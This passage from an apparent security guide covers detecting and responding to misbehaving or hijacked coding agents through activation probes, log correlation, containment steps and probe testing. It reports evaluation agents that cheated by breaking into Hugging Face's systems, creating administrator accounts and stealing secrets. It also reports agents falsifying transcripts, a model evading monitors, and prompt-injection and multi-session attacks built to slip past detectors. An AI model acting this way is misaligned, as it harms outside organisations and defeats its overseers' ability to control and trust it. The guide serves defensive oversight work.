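    start = E.first_seen minus 5 seconds
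    if E.behaviour is "misuse":
        start = beginning of the session
    find sensitive actions A where
        A.session_id = E.session_id
        and A.time is at or after start
    if any A exists:
        raise a HIGH alert containing E, every A
        and the tool calls between them
```

The five seconds allow for clock differences. The event opens before the agent has acted, so the rule should run again whenever a new action arrives. In the example, the rule fires at 10:42:33, when the agent reads the configuration file. The upload follows seven seconds later, which is too soon for a person to respond but leaves enough time for an automatic block. If sensitive actions are as rare among false alarms as in other harmless sessions, the rule raises about one alert a day, and 45% of its alerts are real. If 20% of false alarms include a sensitive action, it raises about 12 alerts a day.

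The second rule handles an alert with no matching action:

```
15 minutes after a session with activation event E ends:
    if the first rule has fired for E: stop
    if tool-call, endpoint or network logs are missing:
        raise a MEDIUM alert: "cannot confirm what the agent did"
    else if E.behaviour is "prompt_injection_exposure":
        file E as LOW and keep it searchable by text hash
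    else:
        send E to the normal review queue
```

The rule checks for missing logs first because a disconnected log source would otherwise make every alert look harmless. It then treats the two kinds of alert differently. If the agent read a planted instruction and did nothing sensitive, it probably ignored the instruction. In a misuse case, the answer itself can be harmful even if no tool call follows. For example, a developer who asks for a program that steals passwords may copy it from the screen.

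The third rule looks for a sensitive action with no alert:

```
for each sensitive action A:
    wait 2 minutes for late scores
    if an activation event exists for A.session_id: stop
    if the monitor scored less than 100% of the session:
        raise a MEDIUM alert: "sensitive action, incomplete monitoring"
    else if A is new for this agent and no approval covers it:
        raise a MEDIUM alert: "possible miss by the monitor"
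    else:
        log A and add it to the pool for random review
```

Without its conditions, this rule would overwhelm the analysts. If 1% of harmless sessions contain a sensitive action, it would raise about 100 false alerts a day. The monitor misses a tenth of harmful sessions, or one every ten days, and half of those contain a sensitive action. The rule would therefore catch one missed session every 20 days, so only about one alert in 2,000 would be real.

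But of the three rules, only this one can reveal a session the monitor missed. It covers behaviour that nobody has trained a probe to detect, such as an agent deleting a backup because it misunderstood the task. Reviewing a few sessions from the random pool each week also gives a rough check on whether the list of sensitive actions is too broad.

Software should run these joins before an analyst opens the alert, because an analyst who has to search five systems by hand will use up the 15 minutes before reaching step six.

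### What tool calls reveal without activations

A company could look for unusual patterns in the tool calls alone, without using activations. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a detector, built at the National University of Singapore and Ant Group. It uses a gateway's log of each tool's inputs and outputs and the order of the calls, with no access to the agent's reasoning.

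The detector learns what is normal from past sessions. It uses the order of tool calls to arrange the tools in levels and split each session into short sequences. For example, a clinic's agent extracts a patient's symptoms, analyses them and then asks a department for its checklist. A language model summarises the conditions for each sequence, such as knee or arm pain before a referral to orthopaedics. The detector flags a new session if it contains an unfamiliar sequence or one whose conditions do not hold. It would flag a referral to the ear, nose and throat department for foot pain, even if the agent called the tools in the normal order.

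The researchers tested it on two simulated agents, one for the clinic and one for company purchasing, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions each. Half of the abnormal sessions had unfamiliar sequences, and half had familiar sequences with the wrong content. The best results for each agent, with the same language model judging the sessions directly for comparison, were:

| Agent and language model | Recall | Precision | Recall of the model alone |
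|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | 96.7% | 77.7% |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 93.3% | 94.0% | 49.0% |

These precision figures would not hold for live traffic, because about half of the test sessions were abnormal. Together with the reported accuracy, they imply that the clinic version wrongly flagged about 10 of 300 normal sessions, or 3.3%. At that rate, the coding-agent company would get more than 300 false alerts a day. The lowest false-positive rate in either scenario was about 1%, for purchasing with Gemini 2.0 Flash, where recall was 86.3%. That rate would still produce about 100 false alerts a day.

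The same detector looks much more useful as a second sign. The clinic figures give a likelihood ratio of 0.963 / 0.033, or about 29. If those figures held for the coding agent and the two signs were independent, a session that both the probe and the trace detector flagged would have a 32% chance of being harmful.

It is doubtful that the figures would hold for a coding agent. Both test agents follow a fixed workflow, while a coding agent may read, edit and test files in almost any order. The method also depends heavily on its learned levels. When Liu and colleagues removed them, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B. For a coding agent, it may be more realistic to learn a few stable patterns, such as "reads credentials only during deployment".

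In a technology company's internal attack exercise against an agent that finds software vulnerabilities, the detector caught 132 of 140 sessions in which the testers had altered the agent's path. In one session, a payload hidden in a public repository's configuration file made the agent write its report before it had finished checking the code. No single step looked malicious, so checking each call in isolation could easily have missed the attack. The researchers report no false-alarm rate for this exercise.

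### Attacks spread over several sessions

All the rules so far cover a single session. An attacker can spread an attack over several, for example by asking about configuration files on Monday, having the agent summarise one on Tuesday and having it send the "report" outside on Wednesday. Azarafrooz built a benchmark for such attacks, with 26 malicious scenarios and 28 harmless ones. Half of the harmless scenarios were ordinary work, and the other half had a pattern that resembled an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals.

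Three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the users' messages. One judged each session separately, and one read the entire history at once. The third read only the 50 messages that a program ranked as most informative. Azarafrooz then had a stronger model rewrite the suspicious sessions until each looked harmless on its own or six attempts had failed.

| Detector | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, rewritten | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, attack-like work |
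|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Entire history | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

When the attacker disguised the sessions, a detector that read the whole history did no better than one that read each session alone, even though the history fit in the model's memory. Selecting the most informative messages improved recall and reduced false alarms. The best detector still missed 7 of 26 disguised attacks and flagged 3 of the 14 harmless scenarios that looked like attacks. The benchmark is small and uses one family of models with untuned prompts, so the ranking of detectors is less certain than the finding that disguised attacks are hard to detect.

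The rewriting model had to keep the web addresses, file paths and tool names that connect the stages of each attack, and a SIEM can search for these values. The company could group a month of low-priority events by user, outside address, file path and text hash, then raise an alert if several sessions share an unusual value. This grouping would also reveal a planted bug report that several developers' agents had read. It would do little against an attacker who only asks many harmless questions and combines the answers elsewhere, because those sessions need not share a file or address.

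Grouping the text itself is risky because some of the benchmark's attacks split an instruction to the reviewer across harmless-looking messages, and the instruction forms when a program joins them into one transcript. If an AI triage tool needs text beyond the structured fields, it should therefore get only the sessions that a rule has selected.

### Testing whether activation scores add anything

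Published results don't show how much an activation score improves a detector that already has good logs. TraceAegis and the cross-session benchmark used no activations, while the tests of the Iris probe and of prompt-injection exposure used no endpoint or network records. The survey of agent logs by Wang and colleagues compares what each approach records under five headings, none of them for activations: context, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, written reasoning, and permissions.

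The nearest evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues' programming tests, where activation probes only slightly improved a detector that already used the code and test files, which contained clear traces of the cheating. The gain could be larger for an agent that stays within its permissions, like the hijacked one, but nobody can infer its size from cheating on programming problems.

The company can use its own staged attacks to test whether the activation probe improves detection. It should run the same sessions through four detectors: logs alone, logs with a text classifier, logs with the probe, and all three together. It should set each detector's threshold to give the same number of false alerts a day, because adding any signal will raise recall if the extra false alerts aren't counted. The comparison needs the text classifier because the probe may only be detecting something that is obvious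 from the prompt.

Running every attack through every detector also makes a small test more informative. What matters is how many attacks one detector catches and the other misses. If adding the probe catches six attacks that logs and text missed, and loses none, the chance of a split that uneven between equally good detectors is about 3%:

2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03

The company should also record when each detector first fires. In the example, the probe crossed its threshold 26 seconds before the first sensitive tool call. If the probe finds no additional attacks but regularly gives that much warning, it may still be worth running for sessions where software can block the next call. If the text classifier gives the same warning, the company can choose whichever detector costs less to run and maintain.

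## Writing the incident response playbook

Once an analyst thinks an alert is probably real, someone has to decide, often within minutes, how much of the agent to stop. A playbook specifies in advance which evidence justifies which step, who may take it and what the team must save. For the coding-agent company, a sensible default is for software to suspend a session as soon as a sensitive action follows an activation alert, and for a person to then decide whether the session can resume.

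OpenAI has published the most detailed procedure of this kind. It published it after a July 2026 incident in which staff investigated an early alert and let the agents continue.

### OpenAI's rule for pausing an agent

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a monitoring system with several stages. Activation classifiers run on every token the model writes and pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each using more computing than the last. The investigators examine the tool calls, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

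OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false.

The important part of OpenAI's rule is that responders pause the system when they are unsure. An analyst who can't decide about an ordinary alert usually leaves the system running and keeps investigating.

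The rule suits long training runs better than quick thefts. It allows 30 minutes for the alert and 30 for the decision, so an agent could run for an hour after the system first detected a problem. The hijacked coding agent needed only 34 seconds to send out the database password. Classifiers that score only sampled tokens also could not react to a planted instruction until the model had read it and begun to write.

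OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that the whole system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. The Iris probe reduced Beam's throughput by less than 5% on shared hardware, so the investigators probably account for most of the system's compute.

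OpenAI promised a further post with more details. *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, which calls activation probes "Layer 0", sets out the system's stages. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar system for customers, in which classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. Neither *Pacing model development* nor *Path to Astra* gives a false-positive rate or reports how often OpenAI's teams have had to pause a run.

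According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all external use of Astra with tools. When the monitoring system pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI warns that the system can interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. A company that builds its agent on Astra therefore needs a playbook entry for tasks that OpenAI stops halfway. Someone has to check what the agent has already changed before restarting it.

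### How responders handled the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a test of skill at exploiting software vulnerabilities. Some of the agents looked for ways to cheat and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The technical report from OpenAI shows that the company had several earlier chances to stop them:

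| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool detected port sweeps, which are scans for open network services | Responders traced them to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop |
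| 5 July | After an outage, responders found an unauthorised administrator account in a shared research service | OpenAI took the service offline and revoked credentials, then resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual identity-related calls | Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |

The alert on 27 June was correct, and responders correctly understood that agents in the evaluation were using an internal service to move through the network. OpenAI gives no reason for the decision to continue, but the activity may have looked acceptable because it came from an authorised hacking test. In the triage scheme described earlier, an analyst can close an alert as permitted work only if the target, as well as the tester and the date, matches the authorised test.

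Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that language models sorted its security logs and that a correlation between several signals revealed the compromise. The correlation came late. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises a later report by the company, says that several tools, including the SIEM, produced signals during the attack, but the severity of the alerts stayed too low for anyone to connect the signals. The agents were active in Hugging Face's systems for about 58 hours, including a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day.

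Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, after its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

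OpenAI introduced the 30-minute rule after the alert on 19 July. That alert fired at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents stole credentials that they used to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors. Responders began stopping runs at 17:37. If the rule had been in place and the alert had counted as highest priority, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the theft.

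Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

### When commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face's investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first sent them to commercial models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Safeguards on those models blocked many requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Using its own servers also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

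The analysis affected containment. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had encoded the rest. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials visible in plain text, most of the stolen ones might have kept working.

The coding-agent company should therefore choose an open model for log analysis in advance and test it on records from a staged attack. The company already hosts one model, but the investigators should use a separate copy on machines the agent cannot reach.

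### What an activation alert could have changed

An activation monitor would have helped only if OpenAI had been running it on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company monitored written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI had also switched off the classifiers that block cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities. An asynchronous monitor would not have affected those measurements.

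The monitor would also have needed to detect the right behavior. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so a probe for cyber misuse would probably have raised alerts on agents that were doing the assigned work. OpenAI found that its production safeguards would have flagged high-risk answers in the evaluation as unsafe, but this does not show that the safeguards could distinguish cheating from the assigned work. A probe for agents that exceed their task could have been more useful, but there is less published evidence for detecting that behavior than for any other target.

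With such a probe, responders on 27 June might have seen which passages to read as well as which machines were scanning the network. The agents also wrote down much of what they were planning, so a text monitor could have provided the same information. OpenAI says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI revised that system after the incident, so this result is for a case its developers already knew about. OpenAI gives no corresponding figure for the activation classifiers.

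Activations could matter more with newer models. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to.

Hugging Face could not have used an activation monitor on the intruders, because the models were running on OpenAI's servers. An alert at OpenAI would have helped Hugging Face only if someone had told Hugging Face about it. The 27 June alert had already reached people who understood where the activity came from, so another alert might not have changed their decision unless a rule had required them to pause when in doubt.

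### Severity levels for the coding-agent company

The company can base its severity levels on the correlation rules it already uses for triage, with a fourth level for confirmed damage:

| Level | Evidence | Automatic step | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The agent read a planted instruction but did nothing sensitive | None | An analyst removes the planted text the next working day |
| Medium | Logs or scores are missing around a possible problem, or a new sensitive action has no approval | Hold further sensitive tool calls | The analyst on shift, within two hours |
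| High | An activation alert and a sensitive action in the same session | Suspend the session | The analyst on call and the agent's owner, who have 30 minutes to clear it |
| Critical | Data or a credential has left, the agent has bypassed a security control, or the problem affects several sessions | Suspend the sessions and revoke their tokens | The incident lead, the owners of the agent and the affected systems, and legal and privacy staff, at any hour |

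A score alone is never enough for the High level, even if it is close to 1. The peak score is a poor measure of the damage, which depends on what the agent did and what it could reach.

At the rates assumed earlier, the company gets about one High alert a day if sensitive actions are rare among false alarms, which is few enough to page someone at night for each one. If sensitive actions are common and the number is closer to 12, the company can limit night pages to sessions with production access. The other sessions can stay suspended until morning, since they do no further harm while suspended.

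The agent's owner is a named person responsible for the agent as a service, usually not the developer who started the session. The developer can explain the task but should not be able to clear the alert. In a misuse case, the developer is the person under investigation, so the playbook should specify who may contact them and when.

The call list for a Critical incident should include people outside the company. If the agent has reached another organisation's systems, that organisation may be investigating the same events without knowing whose agent caused them. The company should also keep a searchable record of every outside address its agents contact, so that it can answer when another organisation asks whether one of the company's agents was responsible.

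### Who may stop an agent, and who may restart it

Stopping an agent should require less authority than restarting it. Any analyst on duty should be able to suspend a session, revoke its token or disconnect its build machine without asking anyone. Stopping every session of the agent affects the whole company, so that decision can belong to the incident lead, with a deputy for each shift. Rob T. Lee, who helped write the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem on the Hugging Face incident, says in a post for SANS that the post-mortem covers naming human owners for agents and agreeing in advance who can shut them down.

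The playbook also has to cover unanswered pages. If nobody acknowledges a High alert within ten minutes, software can revoke the session's token and call the next person on the list. OpenAI is building a similar system that would end an evaluation if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. The company eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

After a Critical incident, the incident lead and the agent's owner should both have to approve a restart. They should first explain why the agent acted as it did and confirm that the team has removed the cause. In July, OpenAI resumed its evaluations two days after taking the compromised service offline. The team had fixed the security holes it knew about but had not understood what the agents were doing, and the agents regained internet access the next day.

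### Four containment steps

The four main steps are progressively more disruptive:

| Step | What it stops | What may continue | Cost if the alert was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop generation | The model's current output | Commands that have already started | One lost answer |
| 2. Suspend the session | New model calls and tool calls, and the session's running programs | Use of copied credentials from elsewhere | One task has to wait |
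| 3. Revoke credentials | New access with the agent's credentials | Use of files the agent has already read | One session stops if it has its own token, or about 70 if they share an account |
| 4. Cut network access | Connections to and from the build machine | Activity on other machines | Every session on that machine stops |

**Stopping generation** is fast but easy to undo by accident, because agent software often treats an interrupted response as a network fault and sends the request again. The monitor therefore has to send the agent software a signal that the stop was deliberate.

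**Suspending the session** works best if it freezes the container and keeps its memory, because ending the programs destroys evidence. The suspension has to include any helper agents and scheduled jobs the session has started. Freezing some commands partway through, such as a database upgrade, can itself cause damage. The playbook should specify whether to let these commands finish or reverse them.

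To **revoke credentials**, the team cancels the agent's token, and the owners of other systems replace any password the agent has read. Some servers accept a signed token until it expires without checking for cancellation, so tokens should last minutes rather than days. Responders also have to remove any access the agent has created for itself. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

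Cutting network access is the right step when responders don't know which channels an agent is using. They should leave one connection open for the endpoint sensor, or they will cut off their own monitoring of the machine along with the attacker's access.

Responders don't have to take the steps in order. If software suspends the hijacked session in the seven seconds between the first correlation rule firing and the upload request, the password never leaves the company. The analyst then confirms the hijacking, removes the bug report and searches for other sessions that read the same text. The team should still replace the password when convenient, because the stored session now contains a copy.

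If the suspension takes effect a few seconds late, the incident is Critical, and the team's first task is to replace the database password. The attacker can use the password from anywhere, so stopping the agent no longer protects the database. The team then checks the database's own logs for every login since 10:42:41.

If a model misbehaves without anyone prompting it to, responders may also need to stop its other sessions, so they need to know where all of them are running. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported that every workload using the family of research models behind the incident was shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version. OpenAI is now developing tools that can halt evaluations by workload, agent or task. The coding-agent company may need only a list of which model version each session uses.

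### When software should stop a session by itself

An automatic stop is worthwhile when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of interrupting harmless work. Let *p* be the chance that the session is harmful, *L* the loss that a stop would prevent, and *C* the cost of a wrong interruption. Software should stop the session if:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as:

p > C / (C + L)

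Suppose that a wrong suspension costs half an hour of a developer's time, or $50, and that preventing the theft of the production password saves $20,000. The break-even chance is then 50 / 20,050, or about 0.25%. If the stop would prevent only a forbidden port scan that costs $500 to investigate, the break-even chance is 50 / 550, or about 9%. The evidence from triage compares with these figures as follows:

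| Evidence | Chance of harm | Stop to protect the password? | Stop to prevent the port scan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation alert alone | 1.6% | Yes | No |
| Alert and a sensitive action, if such actions are common among false alarms | 4% | Yes | No |
| Alert and a sensitive action, if such actions are rare among false alarms | 45% | Yes | Yes |

The dollar amounts are illustrative, but the comparison supports different rules for different service accounts. It also helps explain why OpenAI requires a pause when responders are in doubt, since a model with critical cyber capabilities could cause very large losses.

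If every activation alert suspended its session, the company would interrupt 56 harmless sessions and lose about 28 hours of developers' time each day. Developers might then move their work to unmonitored tools, which the formula doesn't account for. Suspending flagged sessions only after a sensitive action would interrupt about one harmless session every two days, if such actions are rare among false alarms. If 5% of sessions can reach production and their false-alarm rate is average, suspending those on the alert alone would interrupt about three more harmless sessions a day.

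Outsiders could also exploit automatic stops. If a prompt-injection score alone can suspend a session, anyone who can file a bug report can stop the coding agent by planting an instruction in the report. For this kind of alert, the better first step is to withdraw the session's access to production and let the agent continue with other work. The software can then suspend the session if the agent attempts something sensitive.

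A faulty monitor could stop many sessions at once. The playbook should therefore set a limit, such as 20 suspensions in ten minutes, beyond which software also pages the engineer responsible for the monitor. Until someone finds the cause, sessions with production access stay suspended, and sessions without it can resume. Lifting every suspension automatically would be a mistake, because a real attack that spreads through a shared file would at first look the same as a faulty monitor.

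### Preserving evidence that can be replayed

The company can examine a model's activations later without having stored them. Activations depend on the model's weights and the tokens it processes, so investigators who have a record of both can recompute them by running the session's tokens, including those the model generated, through the same model. The replay generates no new tokens, so the randomness in the original sampling doesn't affect it.

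An accurate replay requires the following records:

- **The exact tokens of every model call.** A transcript isn't enough, because agent software adds hidden instructions and may shorten a long conversation between calls.
- **The original scores and thresholds**, with the monitor's version and weights.
- **The model's exact weights**, identified by a checksum, along with their numerical precision and any add-on training.
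- **The serving engine's version and settings**, and the type of GPU.

A 20,000-token session takes only about 80 kilobytes to store as tokens, but the company also has to keep old model versions for as long as it keeps the sessions they produced. A 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

A replay will rarely reproduce the scores exactly. Computers round after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions, and a GPU may change that order when it processes the same request alongside different ones. For example, if each result is rounded to three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

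These differences are usually small and matter mainly for scores close to the threshold. The original score should therefore remain the official record of why the alert fired, and investigators should present the replay as supporting evidence. The company can replay some harmless sessions to measure the normal variation. A much larger difference would suggest that someone altered the text or that investigators loaded the wrong model.

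A replay shows only what the model computed. To find out what happened on the build machine, investigators also need the tool results, process records and network logs, some of which disappear within minutes. Software should start copying these records when it suspends a session, without delaying containment.

The agent's own records may be unreliable. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported, from an investigation at OpenAI, that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, investigators should compare the tool calls in a transcript with the endpoint sensor's record of what ran.

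Agent logs are still valuable when investigators can get them. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's explanation that it reconstructed the attack by retrieving some of the agent's logs from an outside machine the agent had used and matching them with logs from its own platform. A customer of a closed model cannot replay a session itself, so it should save the text and request IDs and promptly ask the provider to preserve its records.

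### Recovering after a Critical incident

Recovery is slower if responders can't tell which files to trust. Lee reports in the SANS post that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images because benchmark code the agents had scattered looked the same as real malware. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists measures that worked, including replacing credentials on a large scale and using "immutable infrastructure", meaning servers that a team replaces instead of repairing.

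The coding-agent company can prepare for this by creating its build machines from a standard image. Replacing a machine then takes minutes, so responders have less reason to hesitate before disconnecting one. They should copy the old machine's disk before deleting the machine.

### How the playbook fits the NIST and CoSAI guidance

The company probably has an incident response plan already, and the agent playbook should be part of it. Many such plans follow SP 800-61, the incident response guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Revision 3, published in April 2025, organises the work under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0. The playbook fits these functions as follows:

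| NIST function | What the company adds for its agent |
|---|---|
| Govern | A named owner, and written authority to stop and restart the agent |
| Identify | A list of agents, model versions and credentials, and lessons from past incidents |
| Protect | A separate token for each session, and limited access to production |
| Detect | Activation events, correlation rules and criteria for declaring an incident |
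| Respond | Severity levels, containment steps, evidence and notification |
| Recover | Clean machines, new credentials and approval to restart |

Under the framework, an organisation should declare an incident when events meet criteria that it has defined itself. A reasonable criterion is a High alert that an analyst cannot clear within 30 minutes. The framework also calls for preserving the integrity and provenance of incident data. For an activation score, provenance includes the versions of the model and the monitor.

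The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has published an AI Incident Response Framework that adapts this kind of guidance to AI systems. It emphasizes forensic investigation and the complications that agents introduce. The company could base its overall plan on the NIST guide, which auditors and insurers are more likely to know, and use the CoSAI framework to check whether the plan covers AI-specific attacks and records. The company would still have to set its own score thresholds and decide which agents its software may stop, since both depend on its traffic and what its agents can reach.

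## Testing and maintaining the monitor

A probe fits the activations of one model in one software setup, and changing either can lower the probe's recall without causing an error. The company therefore has to test the monitor before each release and keep checking it in live use. Most evidence about missed attacks has to come from attacks the company stages itself. Real harm is so rare that analysts would have to read about 33,000 unflagged sessions, and find no harm in them, to show that the monitor catches even half of it.

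### Why a monitor is tied to one model

A probe's weights are useful only while the entries of an activation mean what they meant when the probe was trained, and a new version of the model can change that. A change to the prompt template, the fixed text and markers that software puts around each message, can also affect the probe. A probe that reads the last prompt token will often be reading one of those markers, so if a new template ends differently, the probe reads a different token.

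Khatri names new model versions, prompt templates and subject areas as changes that can degrade a probe, and warns that its precision and recall hold only on data like its test data. For the coding-agent company, the main risks are these:

| Change | What may go wrong | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| Serving engine version or settings | The monitor reads the wrong data or misses tokens | Compare activations with a reference, then replay old sessions |
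| Compressed model weights | Every activation shifts slightly | Replay old sessions and check the threshold |
| Prompt template | The probe reads a different token, or scores shift | Put old sessions through the new template and check token positions |
| New model weights | The probe's weights no longer fit | Run the full release procedure, and expect to retrain |
| New tools or kinds of task | Live traffic no longer resembles the training data | Stage new attacks and run the monitor silently |

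### How Undercurrent tests that it reads the right data

The serving engine is the easiest of these to overlook, because the model stays the same. In a language model, each layer adds its results to a running sum called the residual stream, and probes usually read this sum. To save time, vLLM postpones the last addition in each layer of Llama-type models. The layer returns two lists, the output of its final block and the sum so far, and the next layer adds them. A naive hook copies only the first list, so the probe doesn't receive the full sum.

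Suppose that the sum so far is (3.0, −1.0, 2.0) and the final block's output is (0.2, 0.1, −0.3). The correct activation is their total, (3.2, −0.9, 1.7). With the weights (1.5, −1.0, 0.5) and bias of −1.0 from the first example of a probe, the correct activation scores 0.996. The naive hook passes on (0.2, 0.1, −0.3), which scores 0.28, so the alert disappears. The software reports no error, since the wrong list has the right length. The relative error is large:

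|captured − correct| / |correct| = 3.74 / 3.73 ≈ 1

Khatri's library, Undercurrent, adds the two lists itself and stops with an error if a layer returns an unfamiliar format. Its equivalence test checks the result against Hugging Face Transformers, a standard library for running models. The test builds two tiny models with random weights, one that returns a pair of lists and one that returns a single list. It runs each in both vLLM and Transformers with the same prompt, always choosing the most likely next token. The activations at the first and last layers must match to within one part in a thousand for every token. Khatri reports that the first release passed on vLLM 0.28.0, and the library supports only the 0.28 series.

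Passing the test shows that the software reads the right data, but not that a probe still detects anything, because the test models have random weights. The company should repeat the comparison with its own model, at the layer its probe reads and with its production settings. Production engines often use less precise numbers than the test does, so a limit of one part in a thousand may be too strict. The company can measure the normal variation between repeated runs and set the limit at a few times that amount, which would still be far below 1.

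Undercurrent's training example saves each probe with a file that records its layer, type of data and token position. The software generates the live configuration from that file, so nobody can accidentally attach a probe trained on layer 26 to layer 25.

### Releasing a new model or monitor

Once the monitor reads the right data, the company can test whether it still detects the right behaviour:

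1. **Replay a fixed set of sessions**, such as 200 staged attacks and 2,000 harmless sessions. After an engine change, replay the exact tokens. After a template change, put the original messages through the new template first.
2. **Compare the scores.** An engine update should change very few decisions. When Alfano and colleagues replayed one session through SGLang, two probes reproduced their original decisions on all 16 labelled chunks. After a change of model weights, individual scores will move, so the company should compare recall on the attacks and the highest scores among the harmless sessions.
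3. **Retrain if recall has fallen**, using activations from the new model. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained from different random starting points vary a lot, so it is worth training several and choosing one on validation data.
4. **Reset the threshold on live traffic.** The old number has no fixed meaning for a new probe, which might give scores of 0.90 ten times as often.
5. **Run old and new side by side for a week.** If only the monitor has changed, both versions can read the same activations, and analysts can review the sessions on which they disagree. If the model has changed, the old probe's scores on the new model mean little. The company should instead run the same text through both models, each with its own probe.
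6. **Record the versions** of the model, template, engine, probe and threshold, and keep the previous set ready in case the new one has to be withdrawn.

The replay's one weakness is that the old model wrote the answers in it, so the company should also have the new model do some of the staged tasks from the beginning.

### New kinds of sessions

Reflection's tests of the Iris probe suggest that old sessions are still useful after a model update. Alfano and colleagues trained probes on one kind of session from their synthetic campaign and tested them on another. Every probe read Beam's activations, even when a different model had written the session. The table gives partial AUROC for chunks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

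| Trained on | Tested on | Score | Score if trained on the tested kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions written by DeepSeek V4.1 | Sessions written by Beam | 0.897 | 0.926 |
| Sessions written by Beam | Sessions written by DeepSeek V4.1 | 0.926 | 0.919 |
| Simulated tool results | Tools that really ran | 0.892 | 0.903 |
| Tools that really ran | Simulated tool results | 0.948 | 0.947 |
| Direct requests | Adversarial requests | 0.910 | 0.917 |
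| Adversarial requests | Direct requests | 0.934 | 0.935 |

The largest loss, 0.029, came from training on another model's writing and testing on Beam's own. A company could accept a loss of that size for a few weeks while it collects sessions from the new model. The loss from simulated tools was about 0.012, which could be due to chance. This helps the company, since simulated attacks cost less to stage.

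Sessions from a different source are a bigger problem. A monitor trained only on campaign sessions scored much lower on deployment and vendor sessions than one trained on a mix. Mixed training lowered the score on the campaign's own sessions by only 0.007, so there is little reason to train on those alone.

The false alarm rate also depends on where sessions come from. Iris flagged 9.6% of harmless sessions from the vendor Handshake and 19.3% of those from Gray Swan at a threshold meant to flag 5%, although the Gray Swan figure has a standard error of almost nine percentage points. If the company connects its agent to a new ticket system or opens it to another department, it should treat the resulting sessions as a new source. It should stage attacks in that setting and run the monitor silently before relying on the old threshold.

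### Long sessions

In the synthetic campaign, both probes and text monitors became less accurate at locating harm as more text preceded it. Iris was the most accurate at every length. Length may not be the only cause of the decline, because later passages may also differ in content. Only 29 sessions had more than 128,000 tokens before a scored chunk, so the results beyond that length are less certain.

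Long sessions also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. On ordinary coding sessions of more than 128,000 tokens, Iris raised fewer false alarms than two other probes did, but the margins of error were wide. The longest of these sessions had 1.02 million tokens, while Reflection had cut off its training sessions at about 221,000.

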